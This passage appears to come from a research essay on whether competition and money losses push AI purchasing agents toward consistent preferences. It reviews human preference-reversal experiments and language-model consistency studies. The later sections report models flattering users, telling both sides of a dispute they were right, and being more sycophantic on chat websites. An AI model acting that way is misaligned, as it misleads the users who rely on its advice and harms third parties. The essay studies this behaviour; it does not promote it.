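Model 1's share grows if customers think it is better than model 2 and shrinks if they think it is worse. The share changes fastest when the market is evenly split, because many customers could then switch and many could recommend the alternative. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of the two shares, *x*/(1 − *x*), is multiplied by *e* to the power (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*t*.

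Now suppose model 1 is consistent, while model 2's inconsistency costs customers an average of $2 a task. Model 2 is also faster, which customers value at 30 cents. So model 1 is really worth $1.70 more. Both start with half the market, and time is in years. (The dollar amounts and the speed of switching are only illustrative.)

| How much of the $2 loss customers notice | *q*₁ − *q*₂ | Model 1's share after one year | After five years |
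|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | +$1.70 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 15% | $0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | −$0.10 | 48% | 38% |
| None of it | −$0.30 | 43% | 18% |

Competition works against inconsistency only as far as inconsistency lowers *q*, the value customers think they are getting. If they notice less than 15% of the loss, the worse model wins because it is faster. Even if the consistent model wins, customers only use model 2 less, and it remains as inconsistent as before.

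In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to choose AI agents partly by benchmarks (standard performance tests) and partly by word of mouth. Customers can tell others only what they have noticed about their own tasks. A benchmark would reveal a conflict between customers only if its designers compared different customers' tasks.

People often miss costs that are much easier to find than those of an AI agent's inconsistency. Laibson calculated that ink for a $29.99 printer would cost $2,400 over four years of printing 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the ink price per page when they bought.

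A competitor may not gain much by telling customers about hidden losses. Laibson's example is a bank, and the numbers here are made up. An account costs $100 a year to run. Half the customers are naive and pay $90 in hidden fees, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $55. The other half avoid the fees through effort they count as a $10 cost, so the account costs them $65 in all. A new bank now explains the hidden fees to everyone and offers an honest account for $100. The naive customers learn to avoid the fees but stay with their old bank, because $65 is less than $100. A deployer that warned a rival's customers about hidden losses could likewise fail to win them over if they found it easy to protect themselves.

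Some inconsistency doesn't lower *q*. If model 2 gets one customer $1 more than model 1 would and another customer $1 less, the models' averages are equal and their market shares don't change. In practice, the customers who do badly might leave while those who do well stay, which would raise model 2's average without any change in how it chooses. Market shares also don't change if both models have the same inconsistency, which is quite possible if their developers trained them in similar ways.

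### Better results from misaligned models

Competition can help customers a great deal without improving any model's preferences. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user, Alice, who seeks advice from several AIs, none of which has exactly her preferences. In one version, each provider fixes how its AI will talk to her, and Alice then picks the AI that gives her the best results on average.

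Their main assumption is that Alice's preferences lie near the "convex hull" of the AIs' preferences, meaning that some weighted average of what the AIs want is close to what she wants. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for Alice in situation *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be how good it is by the standards of AI *i*. Then there must be weights *wᵢ*, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

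|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action and situation. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one company's drugs. Each adviser is biased, but if every relevant company has an adviser, the biases cancel in the average and *ε* is zero.

They prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing only its own AI, Alice does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2*ε*. Suppose she were doing worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by making its AI behave as a perfectly aligned one would. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so the current outcome must be at least as good as the aligned one by every AI's preferences, and therefore by their weighted average. That average is nearly the same as Alice's preferences, so she can't be doing much worse than she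 would with a perfectly aligned AI.

Collina and colleagues also simulated small versions of this game, with three to five situations, three to nine actions and up to six AIs. Alice's result never fell below the guaranteed level, even in the worst equilibrium, and was usually better. Adding AIs helped, and in most cases going from one to two made a large difference. To test the assumption, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 differently worded instructions, and compared the answers with its answers under the original wording. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single version.

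The AIs' preferences stay the same throughout. The providers change how their AIs behave to win Alice's business. This benefits Alice, but it is evidence against the idea that better results must come from better preferences.

The result also depends on Alice knowing how well each AI would serve her, so a loss she can't see would give providers no reason to improve. Alice is the only user in the model, but Collina and colleagues suggest that, with many different users, a single set of AIs might give each of them nearly what a perfectly aligned AI would. If so, the AIs' choices for different people would often conflict, and nobody would have a reason to complain.

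### Rivals who exploit and makers who repair

So far, losses have mostly been accidental, but a capable rival could seek them out. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, starts with a population of simple replicators that have random reflexes. Some go round in circles, but without rivals this harms them only when they happen to meet the wrong situation. Once some replicators are coherent, they will seek out the incoherent ones, which become "pools of resources".

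A reader of the essay replied that consistency has drawbacks too. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but works 1% faster is more likely than not to beat a perfectly consistent agent on tasks of up to 68 steps. The reader conceded that this stops being true once a coherent agent can exploit the mistakes.

Shahidi and colleagues predict that people will have stronger incentives to exploit AI agents' decision rules as the agents handle more trade. Hadfield and Koh add that customers might buy one kind of agent because it does well against another kind. An inconsistent purchasing agent could then face opponents built to exploit it.

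This is a good reason to expect more pressure for consistency than the toy model suggests, since exploitation makes losses larger and more frequent. But the "pools of resources" belong to the agent's customers. A replicator that loses its resources dies out, while a purchasing agent gets more money with the next order. A sensible exploiter would also avoid notice by taking only a little from each order. Taking 50 cents from each of 100,000 orders yields $50,000, and few customers will complain. If many exploiters compete for the same money, they may offer better prices until there is little left to take, as the competing dealers did with Naif. The agent would then stop losing money without becoming more consistent. Exploitation is most likely to lead to repairs if one or a few exploiters take so much that customers start to leave.

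The developer would then have its own financial reason to act. This is probably the most realistic way for a loss to change a model, because the developer can retrain it and may be able to compare tasks from many customers. But as AI Impacts points out, consistency is not a developer's main aim. The developer would be trying to win back lost customers, who may not want a consistent model.

The owner in Grace's red-ball example will be satisfied once the AI stops paying $15, whether or not its preferences are consistent. Suppose the same model serves two owners, one who thinks a red ball is worth $12 and one who thinks it is worth $16, and the shop charges $14. If the model puts a single value on red balls, it will either buy for both owners, which costs the first $2, or buy for neither, in which case the second misses a $2 gain. It serves both well only if it values the ball at $12 for one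 and $16 for the other. A developer who wants to keep both customers would train it to value the ball differently for each.

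## Experiments with people: whether losing money makes choosers consistent

Economists have run money pumps on people to see whether they would stop losing money. Most people quickly did. But they were losing their own money and stayed for the next round, which is rarely true of an AI instance, so it matters what made them change.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The experiments use an inconsistency called a preference reversal. In one standard pair of bets, the safe bet gives you a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise costs you $1. The long shot gives you an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise costs you $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, yet they ask a higher price to sell the long shot.

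Suppose someone prefers a safe bet to a long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. This leaves them with no bet and $2 less.

The psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported the pattern in 1971, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. In their experiment with real payoffs, people chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases and did the opposite in only 5%, according to Braga's (2003) review, *Preference Reversal*. Carelessness would probably produce a more even split. Slovic and Lichtenstein proposed that people naming a price start from the prize and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance of losing. They later found the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

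The economists Grether and Plott then ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work", reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but the reversals persisted. The typical reversal made up 29% of all choices when subjects got a fixed fee and 26% when they played for real money.

### Taking money from inconsistent choosers

In 1985, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien went further and took money from subjects. Their subjects went through six pairs of bets twice. In one group, the experimenters put each subject through the three trades above once for every reversal and deducted the losses from a $7 stake.

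| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average price gap, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Subjects in the money-pump group knew from the start that the experimenters could hold them to any trade their answers allowed. Knowing this didn't make them reverse less often in the first run, but losing money seems to have made them reverse less often in the second. Even then, they reversed almost as often as the other group. The groups differed more clearly in how much money each reversal would have cost, which was about half as much for the money-pump group.

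*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) used a much harsher design. According to Braga, 83 people each saw three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and stated a preference and a fair price for each bet. If a subject's answers conflicted, the experimenters took money from the subject and asked about the same pair again, until the answers agreed. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop reversing.

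You can also work out from these figures how people did after losing money on an earlier pair.

| Who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had already lost money | – | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 40 (3%) |
| People who had not | 29 of 83 (35%) | 11 of 54 (20%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

By the third pair, people who had never lost money were reversing more often than those who had. This is surprising, because they had been consistent twice in a row. The numbers are small, but it seems that mostly the people who lost money learned from the loss.

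Braga objects that nobody in this experiment ever played a bet, so it made no difference to the subjects which one they really liked. They could avoid losing money with any answers that put the higher price on the bet they said they preferred. They may have learned to avoid losing this particular game without learning anything about what they wanted.

### What the subjects changed

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, set a stricter test by checking whether the lesson carries over to questions where there is no money to lose. They used a money pump in one setting and then asked subjects about hypothetical bets in another, including bets on environmental experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The lesson did carry over. Subjects stopped reversing because they lowered the prices they stated for the risky bets, without changing which bets they preferred.

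So the person in the example would still choose the safe bet but might now price the long shot at $2.50. Unlike a refund for one bad trade, the new price also protects them the next time. The loss makes them more coherent too, but only by bringing their prices into line with the ranking their choices already showed.

An experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), which Braga also describes, suggests that the prices were usually what needed correcting. They offered people a choice between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices they had stated. Among 620 reversals of the usual kind, only 10% came from circular choices. In about two thirds, people took the cash over the long shot, even though they had priced the long shot above that amount.

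Changing the form of the question can make the pattern disappear, even if nobody loses money. In one experiment in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people valued bets either in money or by naming an equally attractive chance of winning. They gave the riskier bets higher values on average when they answered in money, but when they answered in probabilities they gave the safer bets higher values, in line with their choices.

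Lowering a price after a loss is also a rather crude way to become consistent, because a loss can show that the price was too high without showing how far to lower it. Cherry and Shogren found in 2007 that people who had been through a money pump then put lower values on long shots in other kinds of task as well. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions, in which people lowered their bids after bad outcomes. A moderate amount of experience removed the usual reversal, but more of it produced the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot and price the safe bet higher.

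### Markets without a money pump

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, say that ordinary people usually encounter transparent money pumps, in which a trader takes them straight through all three steps, only in confidence tricks. The researchers therefore tested whether normal trading has the same effect. They put 175 students into small groups that bought and sold two bets in auctions, and repeated each auction six times. The safe bet was an 81% chance of £4 and the long shot was a 19% chance of £18.

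Using selling prices, 59 students reversed in one direction or the other in the first round and 61 in the last. Using buying prices, 49 did in the first round and 53 in the last. Trading did narrow the gap between selling and buying prices. In the first round, students wanted £1.46 more to sell the long shot than they would pay to buy it, and by the last round the difference was 53p. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011) likewise found that market experience alone can remove this gap. Loomes and colleagues suggest that some of the gap comes from people trying to bargain in an auction where bargaining doesn't help. People can learn from the auction to avoid that mistake, but nothing in it shows them that their prices conflict with their choices.

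Making a hidden loss bigger doesn't seem to make people much more consistent either. Harrison (1994) calculated that reversals in experiments like Grether and Plott's cost subjects less than a cent per decision, and suggested they had too little reason to be careful. But when he doubled the expected cost of stating a wrong price, subjects reversed about as often as before. Braga thinks that the true costs were higher than Harrison calculated, but that subjects probably didn't notice them.

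In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz are more optimistic about incentives. They reanalysed earlier experiments and found that payments which reward truthful answers bring choices and prices closer together. The remaining reversals look like random errors by people with stable preferences. This is good evidence that stakes can matter, but it concerns people who earn the money themselves.

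List and Millimet's *The Market* (2008) drew on field experiments with more than 800 people and concluded that market experience makes choices more consistent. An earlier version (2004) describes an experiment at a shopping mall, where 277 children and teenagers chose between bundles of juice and chips on 11 sheets of paper and received what they had chosen on one of them. Participants contradicted themselves if, for example, they picked bundle A when they could have had B, and on another sheet picked B when they could have had a bundle with more than A. Those who had come to trade sports cards averaged fewer than two contradictions, compared with about 4.5 for those who were just visiting the mall.

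To check whether children who trade cards are simply more careful, the researchers gave some of the visitors about $25 worth of cards, depending on the hour they arrived, and told them that dealers at the show would be interested. Seven months later, 104 of the 277 came back and chose between packs of gum and candy bars. Those who had received cards and traded them now had 1.93 fewer contradictions, while those who had received none and had not traded had 0.09 more.

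That apparent improvement of two contradictions leaves out ten children who didn't do what the experiment intended. Two never traded their cards and got worse. Another eight took up trading without a gift and improved by about four contradictions each. Returning these ten to their original groups shrinks the gift's effect to about 0.6 contradictions, going by the averages in the paper. The paper's own estimates based on who received the gift are not statistically significant. The improvement is still interesting because buying cards is so different from choosing snacks, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests.

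The children's markets also show that inconsistency can reduce one side's gains even when prices match standard theory. In a separate experiment, List and Millimet used inexperienced children whose choices were inconsistent as the buyers. Prices soon settled where the theory predicts, but the sellers got more of the gains than they did when the buyers were experienced and consistent.

### Choosing with other people's money

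There isn't much sign that people choose more carelessly when someone else pays. Fareri, Stasiak and Sokol-Hessner (2022), in *Choosing for others changes dissociable computational mechanisms underpinning risky decision-making*, had 57 people make risky choices for themselves, for another person and for both together. Participants were more consistent, and more averse to risks and losses, when the choice involved someone else.

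Other experiments differ on the direction of the change. Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Decisions for Others*, found that 34 people were less averse to losses when choosing for a stranger. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney 2017), people came closer to maximising the average payoff for a stranger than for themselves or a friend. In *Other People’s Money* (Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues 2017), people who chose for each other were less patient with the other person's money than with their own. According to *Gambling on others’ health*, several studies have found that people choose for others much as they do for themselves.

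In the experiment by Fareri and colleagues, "consistent" means only that a person's choices are less random. Someone can choose steadily for a cautious friend and for a bolder stranger, and the two sets of choices can still conflict, as they did for the agent that sold an item for $5 and bought an identical one for $7.

None of these experiments made somebody else pay for the chooser's inconsistency and then checked whether the chooser became more consistent. You could repeat Chu and Chu's experiment but take the losses from a stranger's account, and tell only half the choosers about them. If the choosers who knew improved as quickly as the original subjects, and the others didn't, then knowing about a loss would matter more than bearing it.

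### What an AI instance lacks

Chu and Chu's subjects lost their own money, saw the loss within minutes, remembered it and could give a different price next time. None of this is normally true of an AI instance that makes one trade for one customer.

Owning the money may matter least. Loomes and colleagues report that Cherry and Shogren got the same improvement by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, so their subjects learned without losing anything. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* found that people's answers began to fit stable preferences, apart from random errors, once they could watch the gambles played, even if they weren't paid. It suggests that watching the outcomes let them "keep score". An AI instance whose instructions explained money pumps might therefore avoid some reversals within its own task.

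An AI agent can't track losses across tasks it never sees. If three instances handle the purchase, the swap and the sale, none of them has a loss to learn from. Each also starts without experience, like a subject seeing the first pair of bets. If Chu and Chu had brought in new people for every pair, the reversal rate would presumably have stayed at about 35%, however much money earlier subjects had lost.

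A shared record of past trades would help only if it showed the purchase, the swap and the sale together. A developer could also retrain the model, but retraining on one task may not change its choices in another.

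## Tests of language models: how far their choices conflict across tasks and users

The experiments with people mostly tested for preference reversals. Language models, the systems behind most AI agents, contradict themselves in several ways, and researchers call nearly all of them "inconsistency" or "incoherence". Only some are likely to cost anyone money, so this section distinguishes four of them. In these made-up examples, a purchasing assistant estimates what supplies are worth to a shop.

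| Kind of inconsistency | Example |
|---|---|
| Random variation | The assistant values a box of paper at $40, then at $43 when it gets the same question again |
| Sensitivity to wording | It says $40 for "printer paper" and $46 for "paper for the printer" |
| Conflicting valuations | It always values paper at $40 and ink at $50, but always swaps ink for paper |
| Different treatment of users | It says $40 for one shop and $46 for another with the same needs |

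Averaging many answers to the same question removes random variation but no other kind of inconsistency. A dealer could profit from random variation by repeating an offer until the assistant happens to accept it. Conflicting valuations are easier to exploit, because the same trades work every time. Treating users differently is a fault only if they want the same thing or their question has one right answer.

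### Noise and wording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, separately measured how random variation and wording affect models' verdicts. Four models, all older than today's best, judged 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers then repeated the question, or changed how the post told the story without changing the quarrel.

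| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| One sentence or trivial detail | 7.5% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |

Trivial edits made little difference beyond the noise, but retelling the post as a plain first-person dilemma, or as a story about "the main person", had a clear effect, even without switching to the other person's side.

Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. In a smaller test, a model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions only 35.7% of the time. That figure may understate how stable the verdicts usually are, because the researchers deliberately filled a quarter of the sample with cases in which nobody was at fault, and the verdicts on those cases were the least stable.

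Anthropic's "hot mess" paper, from early 2026, uses "incoherence" in a different sense. It splits a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts, and defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Critics dispute how much this measure reveals about a model's goals. One difficulty is that incoherence can rise even when a model's answers vary no more than before. If bias contributes 9 points of error and variance contributes 1, incoherence is 10%. If a better model cuts bias to 1 point and variance stays the same, incoherence rises to 50%. An agent that went round the same money pump on every attempt would have no variance, so it would count as perfectly coherent by this measure.

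### Rankings that don't fit together

The main evidence that models have consistent values comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). The study asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to allow for noise. It then checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets formed cycles, whereas random choices would produce them in 25%. Smaller models had more cycles, so the study concluded that values become more coherent as models grow.

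Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test and reached a less favorable conclusion. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. In one of these "ladders", a person is happy for ten minutes, and the happiness ranges from a faint flicker to the most intense of their life. The researchers had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers more happiness to less, making the person happier should never make the model less likely to choose that happiness over, say, saving an alligator.

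On average across 16 set-ups, the models' choices stayed consistent all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of comparisons. The project's website, also called *Incoherent Values?*, gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which chose happiness over the alligator less often when the happiness exceeded the best moment of the person's life than when it equalled it. Misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain this, because the models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

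Bigger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning raised the scores of five, including GPT-5.4, which rose to 58.6%.

The pass rate measures whether a model's choices move in the wrong direction, which is not the same as counting money pumps. A drop from choosing happiness 50% of the time to 48% counts as a failure, even though it could easily be harmless. A model that saved the alligator every time would pass, because its choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices also changed unusually little from one end of the ladders to the other.

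The two papers also conflict less than they seem to. Three random outcomes from a list of 500 will usually differ a lot in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A model could rank parrots, property rights and alligators consistently and still rank options inconsistently when they differ only slightly. Each inconsistency of this kind does little harm, which makes it harder for a customer to notice.

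*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether the remaining conflicts could be noise, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes random mistakes, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this condition on every set of questions, by more than a single ranking with random noise could explain. As its title suggests, the paper proposes instead that a model has several rankings. The test did not involve customers, but if different tasks bring out different rankings, a model's choices for different customers could conflict even when each choice looks sensible.

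Models may be even less consistent about their own circumstances. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models trade-offs on topics such as shutdown, oversight and leisure time. They found coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

### What a customer would pay

A purchasing agent has to estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this by giving them short descriptions of imaginary customers looking for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. They asked the models how much the customer would pay for an item, and how far the price of offer B would have to change before the customer was indifferent between it and offer A.

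The answers should be related. Let *v* be the most the customer would pay for each item. Let *p* be the listed price of A, *q* the listed price of B, and *r* the amount by which B's price could rise. Then

*r* = (*v*(B) − *q*) − (*v*(A) − *p*).

Suppose both flights cost $300, and the model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for A and $450 for B. B is worth $50 more to the customer, so its price could rise by $50 before A became as good a deal. If the model's estimate of that increase is $80, its answers conflict by $30.

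Ford and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times and compared the average answers, so random variation can't explain a large and steady gap. They also looked for the set of values that best fit all the answers. The last two columns show the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices.

| Model | Clear conflicts, out of 48 | Conflicts that reversed the better offer | Error left, flights | Error left, hotels |
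|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 44.9% |

No model's answers fitted a single set of values. Qwen had the fewest clear conflicts but the most error on hotels, probably because its answers varied so much that conflicts were harder to tell from noise.

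Most conflicts changed the estimated value but not which offer ranked higher. When the ranking did reverse, an agent that priced each room separately would book a different room from an agent that compared them directly. A customer given the worse room would bear the loss, but nobody knows which room is worse because the customers were imaginary. Ford and colleagues also point out that people answer such questions inconsistently, and that nobody has yet asked people the same questions to see whether the models are any less consistent.

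The mismatch resembles the one in people who choose a safe bet but put a higher price on a long shot. An online post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports this pattern in language models, although its author describes the work as unfinished. In both cases, the conflict is between two ways of asking a question, so it overlaps with sensitivity to wording. It still matters in practice because a deployer could ask one way in one product and the other way in a second.

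Models do much better when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its risk. Every model avoided portfolios that were worse in both respects. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, the models scored between 0.857 and 1. Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's choices formed a cycle, a counterparty could take wealth from the principal.

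Adding a third portfolio that nobody should want often changed how strongly their models preferred one of the original two. This rarely reverses a choice unless the original two are nearly tied, but a seller who controls which options the model sees could add such decoys on purpose.

### Consistent in one setting but not in another

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, checked whether a model's preferences stay the same when the task changes. Fifteen tests measured how much weight three models put on other people's money, equality and the environment. The same models played three games with a scripted partner. In one game, each player has 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. A contributed token returns less than one token to the player who gave it, but more than one to the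 two players together.

In the tests, the models gave about as much weight to their partner's money as to their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. The results were much more consistent from one game to another, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in another. So the models weren't choosing at random, but the usual tests were a poor guide to how they would choose in a game.

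Instructions didn't remove the inconsistency between tasks. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 instructions telling a model what to care about, as a customer might. One told it to care only about the environment, a weight of 1. The estimated weight was 0.985 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.423 in a game about using up a shared resource. A customer who gave this instruction could get what they wanted in one task and much less of it in the next. Some of the gap may come from the method, because one game may reveal this priority better than the other, and the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction.

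### Probabilities that add up to 2.50

One agent can also contradict itself by splitting a task into parts. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, describes an agent predicting which sector will produce the largest US stock-market launch by an AI start-up in 2026. It asks a different specialist to estimate the probability of each of four possible answers (infrastructure, model labs, applications and other). The four probabilities add up to 2.50, but they should add up to 1 because only one sector can come first.

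Suppose the agent used these estimates as prices and bought one ticket per sector, each paying $1 if its sector won. The four tickets would cost $2.50 and pay back $1, so a company that owned all of them would lose $1.50 whichever sector won. If four customers owned one each, the winner would gain and the other three would lose. The losers would probably think they had been unlucky, since each price was possible on its own.

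The specialists came from four different models, so some of the conflict was ordinary disagreement between models. When Kotawala used repeated runs of a single model in a separate experiment, between 22% and 60% of the inconsistency remained, depending on the type of question. Turning off the randomness in the models' answers didn't remove the inconsistency either.

Kotawala measures inconsistency by the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest consistent set. Subtracting 0.375 from each of the four probabilities lowers their total from 2.50 to 1, which gives a distance of √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75. On questions of this type, a group of stronger models reduced the average distance from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of their combined answers still had some inconsistency.

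Sharing information helped as well. In a test on 20 questions, Kotawala showed the specialists all the possible answers, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' estimates. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. This supports the idea that the ability to coordinate matters, but a shared record may not be enough to make instances agree.

Subtracting the excess with ordinary software works perfectly and takes about a millisecond, but someone has to know that the four questions belong together. That is easy inside one agent and much harder when four unrelated customers ask the questions. The subtraction also corrects only the agent's final numbers and leaves the specialists uncorrected.

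### Agreeing with both sides of a quarrel

The conflicts so far have involved prices and probabilities, where a customer might notice a loss. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too much, can lead it to give two users conflicting answers, with each user seeing only the answer that pleases them.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a test for this, using posts from the forum Am I the Asshole. When the forum had judged a user to be in the wrong, the models took that user's side in 42% of cases on average. In a two-sided version of the test, researchers take a post whose author the forum cleared, rewrite it from the other person's point of view, and see whether the model clears that person too. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, earlier models cleared both people nearly half the time.

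In a recent example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the rewritten post, the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. A model fails the test if it tells both of them they did nothing wrong.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of these pairs on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using both the public chat websites and the APIs, the direct connections that software developers use. DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of pairs on its website and in 82.3% through its API, compared with the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

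It is debatable how much of this is inconsistency. The two posts differ in emphasis as well as in point of view, so the model isn't judging exactly the same evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that a retelling can change a verdict even when the narrator stays on the same side. In a much smaller test, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator of a teacher–student problem in four of nine first-person versions and in none of nine third-person versions. A model could even give both answers by consistently following a rule such as "never blame the person who is asking". But the users want to know who was in the wrong, and on that question the two answers contradict each other.

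Suppose two flatmates disagree about who should get back a $200 deposit. Each describes the dispute to the same model, which tells each of them that the whole $200 is theirs. This is fine if each flatmate wanted help arguing their own case, just as two lawyers can properly argue opposite sides. But if they wanted advice about who was right, at least one of them got bad advice, because they can't both be owed the full deposit.

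Both flatmates may give the model a high rating. The contradiction comes to light only if they compare answers, or if someone at the deployer or developer happens to read both conversations and realises they are about the same deposit. By then, the flatmates may have paid to go to court.

Flattery can make quarrels like this harder to settle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering model were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the model. The user may not see it as harm, so it would not show up in the ratings that guide other customers.

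This is the clearest case for comparing answers across users. When an agent overpays for paper, a reviewer can find the mistake by carefully checking that one purchase. A reviewer who sees only one flatmate's conversation would have to establish the facts of the dispute from a one-sided account, but comparing both conversations reveals that something is wrong even if nobody knows who deserves the deposit.

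### The same request from different people

To audit a model across user identities, an auditor sends it the same request several times and changes only who appears to be asking. The answers can also vary by chance. If a model changes its answer to an identical question 10% of the time, about 100 out of 1,000 pairs of answers will differ even if it ignores the user's identity. The auditor has to repeat the request for each identity and check whether answers differ more often between identities than for the same identity.

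Klem and Peters mention earlier work in which sycophancy varied with the language of the request, such as Arabic or English, and with the user's apparent background, and was especially high for Hispanic users. More flattery is a form of unequal treatment, though the users who get the worse advice may enjoy it more.

Their own experiment is close to an audit of this kind because it compares APIs, which technically skilled people are more likely to use, with websites, which the general public mostly uses. To test three other kinds of sycophancy, including softening criticism that the user deserves, they gave each model the same 1,000 posts through the API and the website. The models were generally more sycophantic on the websites, with an odds ratio of up to 7.56. At that ratio, a model that was sycophantic in 20% of API answers would be sycophantic in about 65% of website answers.

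The difference may come from the product rather than the trained model, because chat websites often add instructions, safety filters or memory that the API lacks. If so, the deployer could remove the difference without retraining the model.

### Different aims and no real customers

An auditor can also mistake good service for inconsistency. Abels and colleagues told some models to care only about their own money and others to care only about their partner's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average estimated concern for the partner was 0.05 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. If you pooled these choices and looked for a single ranking, the models would seem confused, even though they were mostly following their instructions. Similarly, a cycle can be harmless when people have different aims, as when each person in it ends up with something they like better.

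Comparing a model's choices with each customer's instructions avoids this mistake. By that standard, the different treatment of selfish and generous customers is fine, but the large difference between the two games for a customer who cares only about the environment may be a fault. The comparison works only when the instructions are clear enough to check, and a shop's order for "some decent paper" is too vague.

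Most of the tests don't compare the model's choices with a customer's preferences. *Utility Engineering* and Ajayi and colleagues looked for the model's own preferences, and a purchasing agent seldom faces choices like the one between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator. Buchanan and Foster told the models to choose the portfolio they preferred and required an immediate one-letter answer. A model that consistently avoided risk would do well on their test but could still choose badly for an investor willing to take risks. A model might also choose more consistently if it had time to reason, as most models did on the ladders.

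Ford and colleagues described customers, but nobody booked a room or lost money. The models therefore had no losses to react to, and developers faced no costs that might persuade them to retrain the models. Conflicts in the models' answers are a reason to look for losses in real purchases, but they don't measure the size of those losses. Abels and colleagues found a gap between tests and games, so it is risky to use a model's questionnaire answers to predict how it will trade.

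## Trading experiments: whose money was lost

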